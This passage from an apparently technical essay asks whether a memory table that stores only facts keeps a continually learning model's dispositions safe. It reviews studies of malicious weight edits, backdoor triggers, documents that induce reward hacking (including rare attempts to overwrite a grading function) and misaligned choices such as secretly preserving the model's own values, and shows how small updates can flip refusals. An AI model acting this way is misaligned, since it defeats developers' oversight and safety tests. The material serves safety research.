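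A shift in moral accuracy may also come from a bias toward one answer. The benchmark contains about as many good actions as bad ones. If a malicious edit taught a model to call one cruel act acceptable, and the model then called every action acceptable, its accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent, although it would have learned only to favour one word. Accuracy well below 50 per cent, with errors on both good and bad actions, would be needed to show that the edit had reversed the model's judgement.

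### A trait that no weight stores

Ju and colleagues changed personality much more successfully than MEND did, but their method doesn't edit the weights. They first trained a simple classifier for each layer to tell, from the residual stream at the end of the prompt, which of the three Big Five characters the prompt had asked for. In most models, the classifiers for the middle and upper layers separated the three almost perfectly. But the prompts named the character, so the classifiers could have been detecting only the instruction, and the result doesn't show that the model has a character of its own.

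While the model writes, a program then checks every layer at every new token. If the classifier doesn't yet find the wanted character there, the program adds the shortest vector that satisfies it,

Δ = w · (L − b − w · R) / ‖w‖²,

where R is the residual stream, w and b are the classifier's weights and offset, and L is the score it should reach. For example, take w = (2, 1), b = 0 and R = (0, −2). The score is −2, and a probability of 95 per cent needs a score of about 3. The program adds (2, 1), R becomes (2, −1), and the score is 3.

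On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this method succeeded 44 per cent of the time across the six conversions from one personality to another, compared with 30 per cent for MEND. It turned agreeable replies neurotic in 49 per cent of cases but neurotic replies agreeable in only 3 per cent. Replies took about three times as long as normal to generate.

Switching the program off restores the original model. The experiment therefore shows where traits are represented and that adding a vector to the residual stream can bring them out, but it doesn't store a trait in the model. It is relevant to a memory table only because a table can also supply a vector. A table's values are fixed after training, however, and the gate can only scale or partly reshape them. Ju and colleagues compute a new vector for each layer and token from the model's current state, so their success rate isn't evidence of what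 a stored value would achieve.

### Damage or a change of character

Any edit that hurts a model broadly will change its scores on a personality test, so a wide effect needs a check on the model's general ability. Hwang and colleagues rated the small model's replies for naturalness and coherence on a scale of 1 to 5 and tested its programming on HumanEval. The original model scored 4.08 for naturalness, 4.06 for coherence and 14 per cent on HumanEval. Seven of the eight edited versions stayed at 3.99 or above on both ratings and at 12 per cent or above on HumanEval. The version edited towards Perceiving fell to 3.64 for naturalness, 3.78 for coherence and 10 per cent on HumanEval.

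They explain the exception, Perceiving, by a clash between its loose style and the orderly replies that models learn to write. Damage to the model would explain it too, since Perceiving was also the only tendency that human annotators didn't recognise more often after editing. The results for the other seven are harder to attribute to damage, because edits towards opposite tendencies moved the replies in opposite directions. Damage would not make a model more logical after one set of edits and more emotional after another.

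Hwang and colleagues also report quality scores for Mistral, but these are identical to the small model's scores. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the Mistral scores don't count as a second check.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on four general tasks after each kind of edit.

| Accuracy (%) | Yes-or-no questions | Natural Questions | School mathematics | Inference between sentences |
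|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.2 | 33.0 | 99.6 | 85.2 |
| ROME, malicious | 61.8 | 33.5 | 99.6 | 84.6 |
| ROME, benevolent | 61.0 | 33.1 | 99.4 | 84.5 |
| FT-M, malicious | 61.2 | 33.2 | 99.6 | 85.1 |
| FT-M, benevolent | 61.4 | 32.7 | 99.6 | 85.1 |

No score dropped by more than 1.2 points, which they take as a sign that a malicious edit would be hard to notice. The mathematics scores are suspiciously high, because a model of this size doesn't normally solve almost every problem, especially when it has to give the number without any working. That test probably didn't measure reasoning. The results on the other three tasks make general damage unlikely, but they can't rule out that the model now leans towards one moral verdict, because none of the four tasks requires a verdict.

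Ju and colleagues found that MEND lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 6.5 points across three models and hardly strengthened the wanted trait. Their own run-time method kept MMLU within about 1.5 points of the original, so changing a model's character doesn't necessarily require a loss of general ability.

### Weights for every token and slots for a few

All these edits changed feed-forward matrices that every token passes through, whereas a memory slot contributes only when the model reads it. This affects the spread described above, because in a memory c is roughly the share of the weight that ordinary conversation puts on the slots an update changed. If c is 0.01 instead of 0.1, 12 updates that share a manner would give a new context 11 per cent of the full push instead of 72, and a hundred updates would give it 63 per cent. Sparse reading would slow the spread of a trait without preventing it,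 and a model that learns from its users every day could soon pass a hundred updates. If the selection rule kept the changed slots almost entirely out of ordinary conversation, c would be close to zero and the trait would stay in the contexts where it was trained.

Using "I" as the subject of an edit wouldn't work well in a memory layer. The model reads the slots for such a common word in every batch of background text, so TF-IDF would give them a score of zero. In a hashed table like DeepSeek's, the shortest sequence with its own row has two tokens, so the edit would have to go into rows such as the one for a full stop followed by "I". The model looks up these rows constantly, but their gates tend to be small, and EngramEdit deliberately puts little of a change into frequent rows.

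The scenarios of Huang and colleagues would suit a memory much better. "Discussing group project contributions" is a rare phrase with a definite answer attached, much like a fact. Some direct evidence comes from an additional test in which Huang and colleagues used GRACE, an editor that keeps keys and values in a small store beside one layer and uses a value only when the layer's input is close to its key. They report that GRACE changed answers to moral dilemmas about as effectively as the other editors did. For wide shifts in moral accuracy, they single out ROME and FT-M, which both rewrite weights that the model uses at every token.

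## When learned facts change how a model behaves

Huang and colleagues' edits specified what the model should do in each scenario. Most of what a released assistant would learn is plain fact, such as a new address or a user's allergy, and the argument for a memory that stores only facts assumes that such facts don't change how the model behaves. An allergy should change the recipes the assistant suggests. A more troubling possibility is that a model is trained on statements about how some assistant behaves and starts to behave that way itself, although no training text showed the behaviour and no user asked for it.

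### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, called this ability out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use information that it saw only in training and that isn't in the prompt. When the prompt does contain the information, such as an instruction to answer in German, attention can carry it to the place where the reply begins.

"Taken Out of Context" (Berglund et al., 2023) describes an experiment with seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and no training in following instructions, on brief descriptions of the chatbots, without example replies from any of them. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a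 question, and counted how often its reply fitted the description. The model had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing.

When the training text contained 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, at most 6 per cent of the model's replies matched the description, compared with 2 per cent before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When the text contained 300 different rewordings instead, 17 per cent of replies matched. Adding examples of three other chatbots' behaviour made no difference unless the training text also included rewordings. Larger models did better than smaller ones in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA.

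Seventeen per cent is a low score, but even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions about as well as possible when asked. They were worse at acting on them, so asking a model which language Pangolin uses would not have shown whether it would go on to speak German. Lin and colleagues also teach each fact with a batch full of rewordings. This is the usual way to make a model retain a fact, and it is also the condition under which Berglund and colleagues saw facts change how a model behaves.

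### Which assistant a statement is about

A model can learn many facts about an assistant without applying any of them to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he won't look for it until he realizes he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, learning that "Iris keeps her answers short" can shorten a model's replies only if the model connects Iris with the assistant whose reply it is writing.

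In one experiment, some documents said that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant, so the model had to combine these facts to know that it should answer in German. The best model replied correctly 9 per cent of the time on average, but with one form of prompt the GPT-3 models answered most of the questions meant for Pangolin in German. Berglund and colleagues also found that training a model on a sentence of the form "A is B" doesn't make it more likely to say that B is A. A model that has learned "Iris is the firm's assistant" may therefore fail to produce the name Iris when the prompt mentions only the firm's assistant, although an operator's hidden instruction to be Iris would supply the name.

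The source of a statement can matter too. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. The training text also described some of these chatbots without naming a source, and 75 per cent of those descriptions agreed with one of the outlets. For the remaining chatbots, the model repeated that outlet's version 92 per cent of the time. The experiment tested only recall, but it suggests that a model may not give an angry customer's claim about an assistant the same weight as a claim from the assistant's developer.

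A stored description can also influence what a model learns in later training. Berglund and colleagues trained two copies of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on the chatbot descriptions, but left Pangolin out of the second copy's text. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores highly, on a prompt that asked Pangolin in English for a film review. A positive review scored up to one point and any reply in German scored ten. After 500 steps, the copy that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88 per cent of the time and scored 9.16 on average. The other copy never learned to reply in German and scored 0.95. Afterwards, the first copy also tended to reply in German under other chatbots' names, so a fact about one chatbot had led to a more general habit once training rewarded it. A released model that learned from both statements and users' feedback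 could go through the same two stages.

### Documents about reward hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that goes against the intent of the request. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated two large sets of artificial documents to train models on. One set described Claude as always gaming its rewards when it gets the chance, and the other described Claude as following the user's intent and never gaming its rewards. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither showed an example of it.

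The team further trained several pretrained models on one set or the other. They then gave the models office tasks that included a temptation, such as a request for a glowing review of a phone with known faults. Another model judged the replies. The table shows the results for the largest model in a series of different sizes and for a separate, smaller model called Haiku.

| Share of replies (%) | Before the documents | After "Claude games rewards" | After "Claude never does" |
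|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Largest model, private notes about maximising reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, private notes about maximising reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The judge had to apply vague criteria, such as whether a text was pretentious, so some of the replies it marked as reward hacking were probably harmless. One of the middle-sized models didn't get worse after the first set, and the smallest didn't improve after the second. The reasoning in the private notes is better evidence because it was almost absent beforehand and increased more in larger models.

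Serious cheating stayed rare. After a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku was tested on programming tasks where it could overwrite the function that graded it. It tried this in 0.09 per cent of cases if it had been trained on the first set of documents, and in 0.02 per cent if it had not. More realistic assistant training brought the rate back to zero or close to it, and the subtler effects that survived were much weaker. But when the team later put models into an environment that also rewarded cheating, those trained on the first set reasoned about reward much more often than the others, although all of them had looked similar just before.

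Hu and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and they note that the documents slightly reduced the models' general ability. The order of events would be less favourable for a memory that learns after release than in their experiment, because the statements would arrive after the assistant training, with no later stage to remove their effects. But the assistant's character would also be more settled by then, so it might resist the change. Their main experiments don't test this.

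Other researchers use such documents deliberately to give a model a habit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that the researchers wanted to write a certain marker in its replies. They had another model turn 11 key facts about a fictional world into documents of 75 types per fact, from blog posts to academic papers, and trained Qwen3.5-27B on them for one pass with a rank-64 LoRA. They left out a step that normally keeps a model from talking about the facts it has learned, because they wanted the behaviour to appear on many kinds of input.

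### The same question in pretraining

Web text contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a model is trained on them long before it is trained as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text contained about AI systems. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the text was added artificial documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and chose either badly or well.

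They then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as designing a successor that would secretly keep the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks that the documents did not cover.

| Misaligned choices (%) | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
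|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents on AIs that choose badly | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents on AIs that choose well | 9 | 6 |

The documents about bad choices had a small effect, which didn't extend to the other scenarios. Removing ordinary talk about AI from the web text had a larger effect, so that text may already have contained most of what such documents could add. The documents about good choices worked far better, and worked about as well on scenarios they hadn't covered.

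These results all come from multiple-choice questions, so a model could have learned to recognise the option that sounds responsible without becoming more responsible in a long task. The textbook scenarios don't rule this out because they have the same format. The difference remained after later assistant training. When the prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good choices picked the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. After this training, the model that had read about bad choices did somewhat better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think this may be because training can more easily target behaviour that a model already shows clearly.

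Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. This is closer to updating a model after release, but even this late stage changed every weight in the model and lasted about 50 billion tokens.

### Why some documents have no such effect

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers traced features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to bad characters back to texts written by people. Fine-tuning models on those texts did not make them coherently malicious. At higher learning rates they mostly became incoherent, and random web pages had the same effect. But when another model turned the same content into pairs of instructions and replies, training on the pairs made Gemma 3 misbehave in up to 10.4 per cent of its answers, with less than 10 per cent incoherent.

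According to the paper, fine-tuning attaches a bad character that already exists from pretraining to the role of the assistant, rather than creating a new one, and pairs of instructions and replies point to that role directly. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) similarly assumes that a pretrained model can imitate many characters and that assistant training picks one as the default. How far a new behaviour spreads would then depend on how the character that the training text calls up is related to the default one.

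This may also explain why the documents of Hu and colleagues had an effect. They were about Claude by name, so they described the character the model would play, whereas a web page written by a stranger usually describes somebody else. The documents' artificial wording may also have contributed. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different kinds of misbehaviour. If this explanation holds, an update about a firm's address or a town's history should not change the model's character, but an update that mentions the assistant, or is written as a conversation with it, deserves more care.

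Statements can also affect how far a model generalises a habit it learned in some other way. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models which had learned reward hacking also misbehaved more broadly, and that ordinary safety training fixed this in chat but not when the models carried out tasks on their own. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour removed the broader misbehaviour. So what a model had read about the meaning of reward hacking seems to have determined whether reward hacking changed its character. A memory update that created such an association could in principle do harm even if it didn't teach any behaviour directly.

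### One added vector

None of these experiments used a memory layer. Whether one could have the same effect depends partly on how training produces that effect in ordinary weights. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRAs only on the feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in scenarios that didn't label the options, then tested whether it would describe itself as risky or safe.

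A LoRA on layer 22 alone did as well as LoRAs on all the layers. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector it added to the layer's output at 20 tokens of training text and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the LoRA was roughly adding one fixed vector at varying strength. When the team trained a single vector directly and added it just before the reply, it changed the model's self-description about as much as the LoRA had. They suggest that the model already has a representation of riskiness, which it uses both to make choices and to describe itself, and that training finds a vector pointing to it.

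In another task, the training text contained only facts, the distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other places, and the model then had to name the real city and answer questions about it. The vector acted only on the tokens of the code name. A slot or table row that the model reads at a name could plausibly do the same, so a memory could probably support this kind of inference from harmless data. Riskiness needs its vector at the start of every reply, so a memory would have to store it in slots that the model reads whenever it begins to answer.

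In a backdoor task, the model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. More surprisingly, adding a single vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on new examples. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the vector directs attention to the trigger. If a table could supply such a vector, it would add the same vector in every conversation, and the frozen backbone would limit the behaviour to the few that contained the trigger. The model with the vector and the LoRA version both mostly failed to report that they had a backdoor.

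These tasks trained the model on choices or data points, and nobody has shown that the documents Hu and colleagues used affect behavior through a single vector. The vectors that Wang and colleagues extracted from trained LoRAs were also less reliable than the LoRAs.

### Would the effect carry over to a memory table?

A fact written into a model's memory can shape its conduct only if the model uses the fact in situations unlike those its wording describes. Results for memory tables are mixed. The modules that Gao and colleagues added to GPT-2 seldom produced a learned fact when the question was worded differently, but the model that Cai and colleagues edited used its new facts well in multi-step questions once it could write out the steps. Neither study examined whether the new facts changed the model's conduct.

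Facts in ordinary weights have the same weakness. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) treats it as established that models can recite facts learned in training but fail to combine them, and finds that varied examples make new facts easier to use. It also reports that when a model answered a question wrongly after 20 later updates, its probabilities still showed traces of the original fact. So if a developer overwrites an unwelcome statement, the old statement may still affect the model even when it answers a test question correctly.

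The amount of text that Hu and colleagues used is less of an obstacle than it seems. Most of the change in their models came within about the first 59 million tokens. Lin and colleagues used nearly as much in their document experiment, which ran for 1,824 steps with 64 texts of up to 512 tokens each, or nearly 60 million tokens. But their texts covered passages for a hundred unrelated questions, while Hu and colleagues' documents about Claude repeated a handful of claims. A memory that learned from users would rarely receive one claim that often unless somebody arranged it.

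Model size is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to test this. Berglund and colleagues found that small models are much worse at acting on a description than at recalling it. If repeating their experiment on the 1.3-billion-weight model of Lin and colleagues showed no change in behavior, the model might be too small to infer how to behave from the statements, regardless of how they were stored in its weights.

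### An experiment that could decide it

The cleanest test would teach the same statements to two copies of a model, one by sparse memory finetuning and the other by LoRA, and compare how the copies behave once they know the statements equally well. Goyal and colleagues showed that a memory can be added to an already trained model, so the experiment could add memory layers to a released chat model of, say, 8 billion weights and make both copies from it. LoRA training would leave the memory table frozen.

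The statements would concern Iris, the firm's assistant. One set would describe her manner directly, for example with the claim that she never wastes a word on customers. A second set would only imply it, for example with the claim that her makers modelled her on a drill sergeant in an old film. A third would make the same claims about Orla, an assistant at another company. If training on the statements about Orla also made the model's replies curt, the cause would be the tone of the training text or damage to the model, not a belief about Iris. Each statement would need hundreds of rewordings, none of which could contain a sample reply.

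To match the two versions fairly, the team should give each method its own best settings, because Lin and colleagues found that LoRA learned their trivia better with AdamW, while the memory forgot less with plain gradient descent. The team would save each version at many points in training and test it on questions about Iris that the training hadn't included. They could then compare versions that answered, say, 90 per cent correctly. If they matched the versions only on recall, however, they might mistake a difference in how well the model uses any fact for a difference in how safely it stores facts about itself. *Cortex* (2026), which adds a new adapter to a frozen model for each update, compares two variants after 50 factual updates. They recalled the new facts almost equally well, at 95.3 and 95.6 per cent, but scored 49.4 and 30.7 per cent on questions that required combining facts. To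 measure how well each version uses facts in general, the team would need a second set of harmless facts, perhaps about a town.

The test of conduct would use ordinary requests that never mention Iris's manner, half of them with the hidden instruction "You are Iris". Judges would rate how curt each reply was without knowing which version had written it. Each version would have to write about 520 replies to give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise as large as the one Hu and colleagues saw in their largest model, from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent. Each method would also need several training runs, since one run may pick up the trait by luck.

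| LoRA version | Memory version | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Nothing about memory, because the statements or the model were too weak |
| Curt | No change | Writing to the table keeps such statements from shaping conduct, at this size and recall |
| Curt | Curt only with "You are Iris" | The table confines the trait to prompts that name the assistant, as many operators' prompts do |
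| Curt | Curt | A table of facts gives no protection against this route |
| No change | Curt | The selection rule has probably picked slots that the model reads when it replies |

Two more measurements would show why. If the trait is in the table, restoring the changed slots to their original values should remove it, much as it removed the new answers in the work of Cai and colleagues. Measuring the share of lookup weight that falls on those slots in ordinary requests would show whether the model reads the statements about Iris directly or whether they affect the reply only through the place where her name appears. The team should also run the memory version twice, once with web text and once with chat as the background for choosing slots, because the replies could stay neutral with one and turn curt with the other.

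## Is a memory meant for facts safer by design?

Comparing the two versions of Iris would settle one step in the argument that a developer can safely let a released model keep learning if all the learning goes into a store for facts. The argument is a response to models losing their refusals under ordinary fine-tuning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, continual learning updates the same weights that hold safety training. A separate store looks like the natural solution.

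Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, though several works contain parts of it. Cai and colleagues want to separate the storage of facts from general-purpose computation, so that an operator can revise the facts without changing the rest, but they are concerned with general abilities, not character. Li comes closer by putting each user's facts in table rows and the skill of reasoning about them in shared weights. Li says the mechanism forces this split, because rows can't join one fact to another, but is concerned with damage to unrelated text and leaks between users. Safety researchers have asked for something related. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends memories that people can read, edit, delete and roll back, and prefers text files to changes in weights.

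The following version joins these pieces, and none of these writers is committed to it.

1. The store holds only facts.
2. The model's dispositions are in the backbone, which stays frozen.
3. Whatever is frozen keeps working as it did before.
4. New facts don't alter conduct.

If all four premises are true, learning confined to the store can change the model's answers but not its dispositions.

### The premises against the evidence

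The lookup formulas don't limit a store to facts, and Fogel and colleagues showed that a memory can carry harmful behaviour. Gao and colleagues trained modules on plain statements, and the modules learned to give unknown towns the founding years of known ones. This weakens the best counterargument, which is that a store will hold only facts if its training text contains only facts.

The claim that dispositions are in the backbone has better support, since researchers have found refusals and insults in ordinary feed-forward layers. The claim is weaker for a model whose memory is added after it has been trained. Goyal and colleagues replaced the feed-forward weights of three layers in a small chat model with memory layers. The model's text immediately got worse, so they trained the new memory on general instruction data until the model could write coherently again. The frozen part of such a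 model no longer includes everything its developers tested, and some of its manner of answering may now be in the memory table. Gupta and colleagues added memory beside the feed-forward layers, which avoids discarding any weights, but they still trained it on chat replies first.

Frozen layers can behave differently after a memory update because their inputs change. In Wu's model, the vectors for mathematics questions shifted although no weight above the table had changed. If an update changes what the memory adds by Δ, a frozen layer that computed f(h) from the residual stream h now computes f(h + Δ). Suppose that a late layer starts a refusal whenever h scores above 2 on some measure of danger, and that a request scores 2.3. If the new contents of a slot lower the score by 0.5, it falls to 1.8 and the model complies, even though the layer's weights are unchanged. Gao and colleagues likewise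 warn that the frozen weights in their own experiment do not guarantee a fixed residual stream or fixed gates.

The best reply is that Δ is exactly zero until the model reads a changed row. This is true, and errors do mostly occur where this would lead us to expect them. Cai and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the new errors on unrelated questions involved rows that their edits had changed.

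Facts about the assistant can change its behaviour, as the documents about Claude and reward hacking showed, so the premise that facts don't affect behaviour does not hold for them. Defenders of the premise can answer that such facts are rare and easy to recognise, but their argument then depends on somebody filtering them out.

Only the narrower guarantee that Wu proved, for texts that use none of the altered rows, still holds. It covers far fewer conversations than the original conclusion, but an operator can check whether it applies.

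### Four ways for a store to be "fact-only"

The argument appeals partly because of the phrase "fact-only memory". The phrase can describe the table's format, the rule that selects slots, a filter on what goes in, or the results of later testing.

A spreadsheet with columns for subject, relation and object limits entries to the form of a fact, but a row of trained numbers doesn't. An intermediate design would let operators write rows only with Li's formula, which computes a row directly from the answer, without training, so that the row steers the next word towards it. Every entry would then mean "after this phrase, favour this word", and a person could read the whole store. This would keep out a curt manner, which no single word expresses, but it would still allow a slogan after "Kind regards", or "No" after "Do you trust your makers?"

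Such a format would also reduce recall somewhat. Li's trained rows recall facts better than the computed ones, but their cosine similarity with the answer word is much lower, at 0.16 to 0.18 against 0.59. The trained rows evidently contain more than the bare answer, and a strict format would rule out whatever else makes them work. Text files, which *angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours, can be read by anyone, but they can hold an instruction as easily as a fact.

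A selection rule such as TF-IDF guarantees only that slots read by every background batch stay unchanged, so it allows updates that teach a habit with a rare cue as readily as updates that teach an address. The rule also doesn't protect recent learning, because Lin and colleagues keep the background counts fixed. If the firm corrects the assistant's mistake about two cleaning products on Monday, the rule won't stop Tuesday's updates from overwriting the correction.

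Filtering would guarantee properties of the training text, such as the absence of instructions, sample replies and statements about the assistant. Cai and colleagues recommend checking that factual updates are true and restricting who can make them. A filter can fail because it judges items one at a time while training combines their effects, so each of the fifty brusque notices would pass as a true statement. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, another essay in the LessWrong series, describes a similar problem in which malicious users could give a learning model one harmless-looking item at a time, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning today can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once. The essay adds that if a model stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what the model kept as well as what it saw. With a table of vectors, a text filter can check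 only what the model saw.

Training examples can also be filtered by how much they would change the weights, instead of by subject. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that ordinary models complied with far fewer harmful requests when the examples with the largest gradients were left out of continual training. This filter would suit a memory of facts poorly, because the sentence about Mill Lane has a large gradient precisely when the model still predicts Harbour Street. The filter would tend to discard corrections and keep what the model could already nearly predict.

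Testing after each update is the only one of the four that measures behaviour. It can guarantee that the model's dispositions moved by less than a chosen margin on the test prompts. It can't cover a cue that the prompts leave out, and in the tampered models of Fogel and colleagues the harmful behaviour almost never appeared without its trigger. For a model that never stops changing, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests testing at regular intervals, but warns that this would take a lot of resources and that companies may settle for tests that don't reproduce the conditions of real use. Li's design would need even more testing, since a million users with their own rows have a million slightly different models.

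### Listing, comparing and restoring the changed rows

Arguments for memory tables usually start with how few parameters an update changes. At each training step, Gupta and colleagues changed at most about 1.38 million parameters, compared with about 9 million for LoRA and 494 million for full fine-tuning. They also measured little forgetting. But a small update is poor evidence that a model's character is safe, since Turner and colleagues changed a model's character with a rank-one adapter.

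A better reason to think a memory layer is safer is that researchers can identify where training could change it. Gao and colleagues could list every row that training on their 50 sentences could change: 7,819 in one module and 7,821 in the other, out of 9.6 million in each. No comparable list exists for a LoRA, which acts on every token.

Such a list can save a developer a lot of testing. Suppose the developer has kept, for every safety test, the prompt, the model's old reply and the rows the model read for both. If none of those rows has changed, then with the same random choices the model would compute the same probabilities for every word and write the same reply, so the developer can skip that test. This follows from the design, but no published study seems to have used it.

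The saving depends on how many rows have changed. A test of 500 tokens on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reads 8,000 rows. If reads were spread evenly over the table's 320 million rows, an 80-row edit like the one Gao and colleagues made would affect about one test in 500. Wu's seven languages changed 0.21 per cent of the rows, so the average test would read about 17 changed rows, and the developer would have to rerun nearly every test. In the layer of Lin and colleagues, a test of the same length makes 64,000 reads from a million slots, so even if a single fact changed only 500 slots, the test would read changed slots about 30 times. Real reads aren't spread evenly, and the selection rule avoids slots that ordinary text uses, so ordinary tests would probably read fewer changed slots than these estimates.

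Restoring the original rows is just as direct. For every request, Li's server saves them, writes in the user's own, runs the model and puts the originals back, so one user's rows are never in the table when another user asks a question. Each swap takes about two milliseconds at most. An operator can detach a separate LoRA too, but only as a whole, whereas Cai and colleagues could switch off a single fact.

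Undoing a single update is harder when later updates changed the same numbers. Suppose a number in the table is 1, Monday's update raises it to 3, and Tuesday's raises it to 4. Writing back the 1 undoes both updates, while subtracting Monday's change leaves 2, a value the number never had. The operator can restore the table exactly as it was on any past day, but a developer who finds in June that an update in March worsened the assistant's tone must either discard every later update or remove the March update approximately and test again. Restoring the table also doesn't undo what the assistant has already done, such as sending emails.

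Comparing old and new rows could give some warning before that. Let u₁ to uₙ be the changes to n rows, and compute

c = ‖Σ uᵢ‖ / Σ ‖uᵢ‖.

If all the changes point in the same direction, c is 1. If their directions are unrelated and their sizes similar, c is about 1/√n, or 0.045 for 500 rows. An update that pushed many slots towards curtness would have a high c, and the developer could then compare the shared part with a known refusal or persona direction. The check would miss a habit confined to a few rows, and it would flag some harmless batches, such as fifty facts that all have years as answers. Fogel and colleagues offer a simpler check, which compares the memory with a trusted copy before anyone loads the model. That works for a finished model, but the memory of a model that learns every day always differs from the trusted copy.

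### Penalties on reuse

Instead of inspecting an update afterwards, a trainer can limit its side effects while computing it. The penalty that Cai and colleagues put on changes to frequently used rows does this, and they prove that it bounds the average effect on unrelated text when the model simply adds up the rows it reads. A short version of the reasoning goes as follows. Let the model read N rows at each position, let pⱼ be the probability that unrelated text reads row j, and let uⱼ be the change to that row. The squared length of a sum of N vectors is at most N times the sum of their squared lengths, so

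average squared change ≤ N Σ pⱼ ‖uⱼ‖².

A trainer can limit the average disturbance by keeping the right-hand side of the bound small. In the earlier example, EngramEdit changed a common row by 0.08 and a rare one by 0.83. If the model reads the common row at one in 100 positions of unrelated text and the rare one at one in a million, the bound is 0.00013. Changing each row by about 0.46, for the same total, would raise the bound to 0.0042, over 30 times as much.

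A bound on the average change helps prevent an accidental change of manner, because a manner that appears everywhere needs the rows that are read everywhere. It does little about rare situations, since it allows a very large change in one context out of a hundred thousand, and a dangerous request may be such a context. Cai and colleagues also cap the vector for each fact at a fixed multiple of the memory's normal output at that point, but near a threshold even a small vector can turn a refusal into compliance.

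The penalty barely reduced learning at the strength that Cai and colleagues chose, and its measured benefit was also small. Without it, the average of their three editing scores fell from 93.9 to 93.4 on CounterFact and from 76.4 to 75.7 on ZsRE. A much stronger penalty would presumably reduce learning more, by preventing the update from using common rows that several phrasings of a fact share.

A penalty can also protect individual weights according to how much an earlier task depended on them. Alssum and colleagues adapted this old continual-learning method, called elastic weight consolidation, to safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* found it unreliable for preserving refusals. The paper reports that 40.2 per cent of attacks on LLaMA-3.1 succeeded with the penalty, compared with 44.2 per cent for the baseline, yet describes the result as worse.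 One of the figures may be misplaced, but either way the penalty gave little protection.

### Anchoring the output

Output anchoring limits what the memory adds to the residual stream, whichever rows produce it. Gao and colleagues took 63 passages of Wikipedia text as anchors and recorded what each memory module contributed to them before any writing. They then trained on

loss on the new facts + λ · average of ‖new contribution − old contribution‖² on the anchors,

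where λ sets how strongly the training holds the memory to its old output. They set it to 5, or to 0 for no anchoring. The table gives averages over three runs. The shift in predictions is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured on Wikipedia passages that were not anchors.

| | Rows only | Rows only, anchored | Rows and shared matrices | Rows and shared matrices, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in predictions on other text | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 |
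| Right answer somewhere in the reply to a question | 5.3% | 5.3% | 28.7% | 22.0% |
| Unknown subject completed with a learned answer | 68.7% | 68.0% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

Anchoring cut the drift on ordinary text by half or more, but it also made the model worse at answering reworded questions when the shared matrices could change too. It barely changed the model's unwanted habit of giving unknown towns a learned year. The anchors did little to suppress this habit because ordinary Wikipedia passages seldom contain the phrases that trigger it. A developer who measured only the drift would therefore have thought that anchoring made the update twice as safe.

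To protect a disposition, the anchors would have to include the situations in which it shows, such as dangerous requests paired with the model's refusals. They could also hold the model's final predictions steady instead of the memory's contribution, so the memory could still change in ways that don't affect the reply. Alssum and colleagues adapted a method of this sort, learning without forgetting, which uses the safety-trained model's predictions on the new training text as the target. It needs no stored safety examples, but it can preserve only the behavior that text brings out, and text such as a customer's change-of-address notices may never prompt a refusal.

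Anchors also add computing time, because the model has to process them during training, and they can block changes that the developer wants. An assistant that learns a user is allergic to nuts should suggest different recipes to that user. An anchor made from the user's old recipe conversations would resist this change as strongly as a change of tone. The developer would have to take the recipe anchors from users without the allergy, and make a similar choice for every fact that should affect the assistant's behavior.
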